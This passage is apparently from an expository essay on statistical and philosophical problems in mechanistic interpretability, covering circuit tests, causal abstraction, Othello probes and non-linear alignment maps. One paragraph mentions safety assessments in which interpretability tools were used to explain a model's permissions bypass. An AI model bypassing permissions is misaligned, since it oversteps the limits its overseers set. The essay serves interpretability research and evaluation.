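A researcher who tests each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small at the usual 5 percent significance level should expect about seven to appear to affect agreement, even if none does. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.9 percent. The Bonferroni correction lowers this chance by dividing the 5 percent threshold equally among the tests, giving a threshold of 0.035 percent for each head.

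Neuroscientists illustrated the problem in 2009 by showing photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without a correction for the number of locations tested, the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a version of BERT with random weights and finds activations that correlate with whether a movie review is positive.

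The paper recommends running the same analysis on many randomized networks. If *B* is the number of these networks and *T* is the measure of success, the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{random}} \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Sentiment probes did better than chance on every layer of the trained BERT, but on none did they do significantly better than on 100 randomized copies of the model. Part-of-speech probes did significantly better than on the randomized copies only in the middle layers. The words themselves already carry much of the information about parts of speech, so even a random network passes it on.

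A researcher who searches the trained model's 144 heads for the best one has to repeat the whole search on each random network, then compare the trained model's best head with the best head in each random network. Twenty random networks are then enough to reach a *p*-value below 0.05, whereas Bonferroni-corrected tests of individual heads would require at least 2,879. Beating a random network is easy, however, because a random network cannot do the task at all.

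A researcher who tests for significance after every new prompt and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one, even if the component does nothing.

### Error bounds that allow repeated checking

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides error bounds that remain valid however often the researcher looks at the results. The procedure is:

1. State which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and how often each should occur.
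2. Choose a score between 0 and 1.
3. Draw an input and an intervention at random, run the network, and update the average score.
4. Recompute the error bounds. Stop when they lie entirely on the right side of a threshold chosen in advance, or when the budget runs out.

For activation patching, the score is the share of the clean behavior that the patch restores:

$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

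where *g* is the logit difference. If *g* is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after the patch, the score is 0.75. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1.

An ordinary error bound allows a 5 percent chance of error at one sample size. Asiaee spreads this allowance over every possible stopping point. With a total allowance of δ, the share for sample size *n* and the resulting bound are

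$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

The shares add up to δ, so the chance that the true average ever falls outside the bounds is at most δ. After 2,000 runs, the bound is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 if the researcher had committed to exactly 2,000 runs. Dividing δ among 144 heads widens the ±0.070 bound only to ±0.078.

A second version is much tighter when the scores vary little. It is based on an imaginary gambler who bets against a possible value of the average at fair odds. If that value is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. The method therefore rules out any value against which the gambler has done so.

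Researchers can also test more of the interventions that seem likely to fail. They draw some interventions from the original distribution and the rest from one that favors suspected failures. They then weight each result by the intervention's original probability divided by its new probability, so an intervention that became twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much. The weighted average still estimates the average score over the original distribution, provided that researchers set the probabilities for each draw before seeing its score.

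Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The circuits' average scores were between 0.959 and 0.972. The betting method needed 102 to 118 runs to show that each score was at least 0.90, while the simpler method needed almost 2,000 or reached its run limit first. On simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits, the betting method was usually 10 to 30 times faster. Focusing on likely failures helped to find them but roughly doubled the runs needed to certify one accurate simplification, from 64 to 131.

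The digit network also shows how much the claim depends on the choice of interventions. One simplification kept 256 of 512 neurons. It agreed with the original network 99 percent of the time when each retained neuron had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but only 69 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent.

The limits on the patching score can also mislead. If a patch fully restores the behavior on half the prompts and does equal harm on the other half, its average effect is zero, but its average score is 0.5 because the harmful cases count as 0. A random patch could therefore get a positive score. To guard against this, researchers can run the intended patch and a control on the same prompts and put error bounds on the difference.

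### Several explanations can pass

The circuits with 3 and 13 heads both restored about 97 percent of the behavior. Tight error bounds show that both circuits pass the test, but not which one describes the computation better. In statistical terms, that question is not identifiable from these results, meaning that they cannot single out one answer.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They removed every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per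 circuit.

They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 different matches across the two algorithms, all with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent. A perfect score therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

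These counts overstate the conflict in one respect. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can contain two copies of a signal, and both explanations are then correct unless one is meant to be complete. Two different algorithms are harder to reconcile. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a test has few cases for distinguishing between explanations. Nobody can carry out the same exhaustive count in a language model.

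More data of the same kind would not help researchers choose between the rival explanations, because all of them already fit it perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied interventions when several mechanisms can each produce the behavior, and a narrower set of permitted explanations when the set is too flexible. If several explanations remain, it advises reporting all of them. Finding a single explanation matters for a claim about which state produced the output, though Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

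### Four tests of a circuit

Denoising and noising test a circuit's sufficiency and necessity by changing the values inside it. Two further tests change everything outside it. With a plural sentence as the clean prompt and a singular one as the corrupted prompt, they are:

- **Independence.** In the plural run, give everything outside the circuit its singular values. Does the verb stay "are"?
- **Completeness.** In the singular run, give everything outside the circuit its plural values. Does the verb stay "is"?

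The network recomputes the value of any part that the researcher does not overwrite. Suppose one neuron copies the subject's number (*a* = *n*), a second neuron copies the first (*b* = *a*), and the logit difference is *a* + 2*b*. Again, *n* is +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The table gives the logit difference after each of the four tests, with failures in bold.

| Circuit | Sufficiency | Necessity | Independence | Completeness |
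|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | −3 | **−1** | **1** |
| *b* | 1 | −1 | **−3** | **3** |
| *a* and *b* | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |

The sufficiency and necessity tests don't distinguish between the three candidates, but only the pair passes the other two tests. Adding an idle neuron to the pair would not change any score, so a researcher must also prefer smaller circuits.

The tests do not determine which connections belong to the circuit. Neuron *a* affects the output both directly and through *b*. A circuit that leaves out the direct connection still passes all four tests, because the path through *b* is stronger. Measuring the logit difference would reveal the omission, since this circuit restores it only to 1 instead of 3, but the choice of verb stays the same. In trained toy networks too, one set of neurons can score best on the four tests while every way of connecting those neurons scores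 equally well.

### Internal evidence compared with the transcript

Another rival to an explanation based on a network's internals is the simpler one a reader could work out from the prompt and the response. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Would this change your answer?* using CHIVE, a system that finds odd behavior in language models, edits the prompt in various ways, and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

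In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a short piece of code in which the call randomNum(10, 2) returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake.

The researchers then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether such edits would change the behavior. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they left out everything in between. This makes the labels more reliable, because with 30 responses per prompt the standard error of a difference can be as high as 13 points. But it also excludes edits with moderate effects, even one that eliminates a behavior with a rate of 30 percent.

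Some predictors received only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations. Two describe activations in ordinary language, and the third is a sparse autoencoder with labeled features. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, none of the tools helped. The researchers measured the probability that a predictor would rate a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Access to a tool changed this probability by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The overall result was the same with other predictor models and with a second target model.

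The tools changed some predictions, but helpful and misleading outputs roughly canceled each other out. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, which the transcript already showed. For one tool, the researchers checked how often the output stated that this part of the prompt caused the behavior, and it did so for only 0.6 percent of the effective edits.

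This is good evidence that these tools add little when the cause is visible in the prompt. The study excluded ablation and activation patching because an intervention would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict, so it is not evidence against those methods. It also doesn't show that the activations lack the information, since a better tool might extract it. Similar tools have helped investigators find behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, where an unusual concept in the activations can reveal the hidden behavior.

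The study also tested predictions about changes to the prompt rather than claims about internal states. A tool could correctly identify the state that led to the mistake without improving a prediction that was already easy to make from the transcript. Most of the behaviors were simple. Cases are harder when no prompt edit isolates the suspected cause, such as when the question is whether a model acted differently because it recognized a test.

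Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses such tools in its published safety assessments to support statements like "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Such a statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it not viewed this as legitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating the tools' output as suggestive until someone tests such a claim with an intervention. Most of these assessments also lack a comparison of the tools' output with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone.

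## When a successful test shows that a representation is used

In its statement about the permissions bypass, Anthropic claims that an internal state changed the output and also says what that state represented. Philosophers call the internal state the **vehicle** and what it represents the **content**. In verb agreement, the vehicle might be the value along one direction at "keys", and the content is that the subject is plural. Researchers can overwrite only the vehicle, so a successful swap does not show whether the content had anything to do with the result.

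### Whether content does any work

Fred Dretske illustrated the worry with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant nothing. A network seems to be in the same position, because the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights regardless of what those numbers represent.

This differs from the exclusion argument, which contrasted an abstract pattern with the exact activations that make it up. Content seems to depend partly on things outside the network, such as its training text. If an untrained network happened to have exactly the same weights, it would output "are" in the same cases without ever having processed a plural noun.

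Dretske's answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), is that content is a structuring cause. An animal learns to move in response to an internal state because that state indicates something, such as food, so what the state indicates explains why the state now produces the movement. Similarly, training connected the number state to the verb because the state varied with the subject's number. Testing this claim would mean training new models on text in which verbs no longer agree with their subjects and checking whether the connection still forms, because the claim is about how the connection arose.

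In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that a representation's content helps explain why a system succeeds. On his account, a system has a task if evolution, learning or something similar has stabilized its tendency to produce certain outcomes. A state represents a condition if it is related to that condition, for example by correlating with it, and the relation explains how the system performs the task. The number state leads to the right verb because it correlates with the subject's number. The correlation doesn't itself act on the activations, but without it the same activations would often produce the wrong verb.

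Frances Egan holds a deflationary view, on which a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes. Describing the system's states as being about edges or nouns is a "gloss" that helps us see how the computation serves some ability we care about. On this view, a swap can confirm that a network computes a certain function at a certain place, but whether to call the state "plural" depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

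All of these views can accept the result of a swap. Shea's is the most useful to experimenters because they can measure both the correlation and the success it is supposed to explain.

Content also has to allow for error. Suppose a model's number state takes its plural value after "news", and the model wrongly continues with "are". If a state were about whatever causes it, its content would be "plural, or the word 'news'", and it would never be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces this difficulty, the disjunction problem, to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. One remedy is to look at how the rest of the system uses the state. Later layers respond to it after "news" as they do after "keys", which is appropriate only if the subject is plural.

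### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew on this literature for three criteria that a state must meet to represent a property in a given task. Each calls for a different experiment:

| Criterion | Requirement | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state carries information about the property | Train a probe and compare it with a control, such as a probe on an untrained network |
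| Use | The system uses that information to perform the task | Remove the information and check whether performance falls |
| Misrepresentation | The state can be wrong about the property | Give the state a false value and check whether the system behaves as if it were true |

Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so it rejects the third criterion and leaves misrepresentation out of its test.

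Whether a state is wrong can also depend on which algorithm we attribute to the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the equality algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. We could say that it misrepresents that pair, or we could attribute to it a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception, fits perfectly and involves no mistake. To call the exception an error, we have to prefer the simpler but less accurate description. One reason to prefer it would be that the larger system tends to correct the output.

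### The board state in Othello networks

Othello is played on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color, so whether a move is legal depends on the state of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written only as lists of squares. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. To rule out memorization, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02 percent.

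The network meets the information criterion. At the best layer, a non-linear probe misread 1.7 percent of squares, compared with at least 25 percent in an untrained network. Linear probes misread at least 20 percent. Both kinds of probe classified squares as black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead classified them as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player about to move, and their linear probe was up to 99.6 percent accurate.

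To test the other two criteria, both groups edited the activations so that a probe would report a different state for one square. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding a multiple of a probe direction *p* to the residual stream at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha p.$$

If the altered board had *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. These are the average errors over 1,000 positions:

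| Change to the board | No edit | Non-linear edit (Li's method) | Linear edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's color | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

After an edit, the represented board no longer matches the game so far, and the network predicts the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Accidental pathways are an unlikely explanation, because they would have to produce almost exactly the right list of moves on many different boards. Li and colleagues' edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. Both groups edited several layers, since later layers can otherwise restore the original board, but *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer also had some effect.

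Researchers produced these errors. Errors that the model makes without intervention would be further evidence of misrepresentation. In a version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games, the top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 percent of the time. If those moves tended to be legal on the board that a probe decodes from the activations, a false board state would help explain these errors.

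The linear edits also help show what the direction represents. "Mine" and "black" describe the same squares when Black is about to move, but on White's turn "mine" describes the white squares. Adding the "mine" direction should therefore turn a square black on Black's turn and white on White's, whereas a "black" direction should turn it black on both. The earlier non-linear probes could recover "black" by combining "mine" with whose turn it was, so they may have performed a step that the network did not.

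The experiments strongly support a variable with three possible values for each square, but the edits do not settle whether the state is about a board. The training data contained only lists of moves, and a different game with the same structure would have produced the same lists. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) cautions against inferring from a match in structure alone that a model represents things in the world. Describing the three values as discs goes beyond what the experiments show, and Egan would call that description a gloss.

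The board state also doesn't explain every prediction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the network's method as updating the board and then using it to find legal moves, but the network may use a simpler method when few squares are empty. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board state in 1,000 late positions still left only 0.112 errors on average, so the board state can control the output there even if the network doesn't always need it.

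### Matching any algorithm to any network

The Othello edits used directions that a linear probe had found. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

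- **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- **Reachable answers.** At every layer, some activations would lead the rest of the network to each possible answer.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for all the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
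- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

The match covers every interchange intervention, including swaps of several variables at once. It does not cover arbitrary values that no input would produce.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Suppose a layer has three neurons and we want its first coordinate to stand for a variable B₁. We number the inputs and give each one's activations new coordinates that identify the input:

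$$\text{input 17} \rightarrow (17.1,\ 17.2,\ 17.3), \qquad \text{input 42} \rightarrow (42.1,\ 42.2,\ 42.3).$$

Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so we can work out B₁'s value on input 42 from 42.1. Swapping B₁ from input 42 into a run on input 17 gives (42.1, 17.2, 17.3). No input has these coordinates, so we can still choose which activations they correspond to. If the algorithm's answer after this swap is "same", we choose activations that make the later layers output "same". We do this for every possible mixture of coordinates. There are always enough unused activations, because the mixtures can be listed and the suitable activations are too numerous to list.

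The map therefore contains the algorithm's answers to all the swaps. The network contributes little beyond keeping inputs distinct and being able to produce each answer.

The hand-built equality network shows why the second assumption matters. Its first hidden layer has the same activations whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1). No map can recover *x*₁ from them, so the network cannot match an algorithm that stores *x*₁ as an intermediate variable. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with exact arithmetic, a randomly initialized transformer almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, so transformers almost certainly lack this obstacle to matching, at least at the start of training.

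### Learning the map in practice

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps and compared them with the rotations used in distributed alignment search (DAS). On a small network trained on the equality task, linear maps again did worse in the third layer, but non-linear maps kept interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) near perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the two equality variables therefore depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps also reached over 80 percent IIA on a network with random weights.

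They then used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the two names. Non-linear maps reached 100 percent IIA even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, a complex map scored nearly 100 percent throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

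The theorem guarantees a map for an algorithm that stores the first object in the equality task, but the trained maps stayed at about 50 percent, probably because they were too simple. The map for indirect object identification also failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences.

### The older triviality arguments

Philosophers had raised a similar problem for physical objects. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states. Suppose a rock passes through physical states *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ while an automaton goes through A, B and A. If we define A as "*s*₁ or *s*₃" and B as "*s*₂", the rock has also gone through A, B and A. John Searle argued in 1992 that a physical process has a computational description only relative to an observer,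 and that the wall behind him could count as running a word processor.

David Chalmers replied that implementation also depends on what the system would have done in other states or with other inputs. Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock actually did. Chalmers also required a computation's state to have several components, each realized in its own part of the system. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, separate the labels an observer chooses for a system's states from the system's causal organization, which doesn't depend on that choice. For example, an observer can choose whether to call a voltage "1", but the choice doesn't affect whether that voltage opens a gate in the circuit.

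Sutter and colleagues' theorem is harder to answer in this way, because their matches hold under interventions and each variable has its own coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore call it an even stronger triviality argument. Although a causal test excludes Putnam's rock, it cannot exclude a map that already contains the right answer to every intervention.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

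The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so linearly encoded information is easy for it to use. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that this limit makes it possible for a state to misrepresent its input. If a state still determines the whole input, some unrestricted decoder can always recover the truth from it, but a linear decoder can be wrong. The Othello network shows that a code that seems non-linear may turn out to be linear once researchers find the right variable.

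But linearity is an assumption about how networks encode information, and it is false for some small networks. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss non-linear variables, but if they allow any map, they will find variables that the network does not have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

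Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a broader version of the problem that Makelov and colleagues found. In this version, a map joins a direction that separates the inputs by some property to an unrelated direction that changes the output. In Pythia-1B, they found a map that made the gender of a singular subject control the number of the verb, so that "man" led to "is" and "woman" to "are". English has no such rule, and the model does not follow it in normal use. The maps were slightly more flexible than rotations because they could also stretch and skew two of the dimensions, but the paper proves that rotations can have the same problem under stricter conditions.

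A more worrying case involved a plausible hypothesis from a benchmark, that Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1 percent of two-digit sums right, stores whether there is a carry. Adding 27 and 64, for example, means carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. Rotations could not find this variable, but the more flexible map could. Copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into the run on 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the hypothesis predicts.

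The researchers then moved activations around the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. In simplified coordinates, the results were:

| Position in the plane | Coordinates | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with a carry | (−1, 1) | None |
| Sums without a carry | (1, −1) | None |
| Carry sum, first coordinate swapped | (1, 1) | −10 |
| No-carry sum, first coordinate swapped | (−1, −1) | +10 |

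Moving a carry sum all the way to where the no-carry sums lie does not change its answer. If the plane held the carry, this complete swap should have the largest effect. The answer changes only when the swap creates a combination that neither group has. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

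Removing the whole plane lowered addition accuracy only slightly, from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1 percent. Other components might have compensated for the removal, so this result alone doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the plane. Together with the failed complete swap, it is good evidence that the map did not capture the variable the model uses.

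### Natural vehicles and independent theories of content

Another response is to require that the vehicle be natural, meaning a part of the network that we would recognize as a unit without first knowing the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is represented. Requiring every variable to have its own group of neurons would settle this, but it would also exclude the directions that many successful experiments have found. Shea has suggested that a vehicle could be a set of points in the space of activations. That allows for directions, but a set of points can also be as contrived as Putnam's "*s*₁ or *s*₃". Interventions alone cannot identify the natural sets, because intervening on contrived ones can control the output equally well.

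A theory of content could supply the missing constraint. If a state has to carry its information in a way that explains the network's success at its task, a map that itself stores the answers would not qualify. The carry-one map would fail too, because the model adds almost as well without the plane. But choosing a theory is difficult. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that a vector's content might depend on its relation to inputs or to outputs, among other possibilities. *The Concept of Representation in ML* observes that theories based only on evolutionary history are hard to apply to language models, which did not evolve. Dretske and Shea avoid this problem by letting learning play the same role as evolution, but their accounts require evidence about training as well as about the finished network.

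### Generalization as a test of explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept all the matches as implementations. They argue that, on an interventionist account of causation, a map only has to predict the result of every relevant intervention correctly to count as one. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Researchers usually observe a small sample of a network's behavior and want to know what it will do on new inputs or after further training. They can't learn that from a map that merely lists the answers to known swaps.

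Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If she does this by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the two judgments, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell the two directions apart. If she fails, her intermediate state represented at most sameness among shapes and faces, not sameness in general. By this standard, the map that failed on new names does not explain how Pythia identifies indirect objects.

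Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether located variables predict when a model will be right on unfamiliar inputs. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. One asks whether a price lies between two limits, and a suitable algorithm compares the price with each limit separately. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

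1. Use DAS to locate the algorithm's variables on prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record the value of a located variable.
3. Insert that value into runs on many of the earlier prompts.
4. Count how often the output is what the algorithm predicts. The higher the proportion, the more likely it is that the model answered the new prompt correctly.

They compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognize correct answers. The scores below are for the price task, before and after the currency format changed, such as from dollars to lira. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

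| Method | Familiar prompts | Currency changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on activations outside the located variables | 0.595 | 0.556 |
| Probe on the located variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On familiar prompts, a probe that ignored the causal analysis did as well as any method, but it lost this advantage when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of ten such changes, which included translations and added typing errors. Its average score was about 14 percent higher than that of earlier methods.

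Counterfactual simulation helped less when researchers knew less about the mechanism. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, it scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810. The questions share little except their format, so the algorithm could describe only a small part of how the model answers them.

A higher IIA generally went with better predictions on familiar prompts, except when IIA was close to 100 percent. Some states in early layers had strong causal effects but were poor predictors of whether the answer would be right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not its answer is right. A state can therefore be a cause of the output without explaining why the model sometimes fails.

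Success on new swaps does not rule out a parasite. The carry-one map worked on sums held out of its training because both of its directions were present there too. Predicting the undisturbed model's mistakes is a harder test. If the model failed to carry, the direction that separates sums by whether they need a carry might still have its usual value, and the map would wrongly predict a correct answer. Neither study tried this test on a map already known to be spurious.
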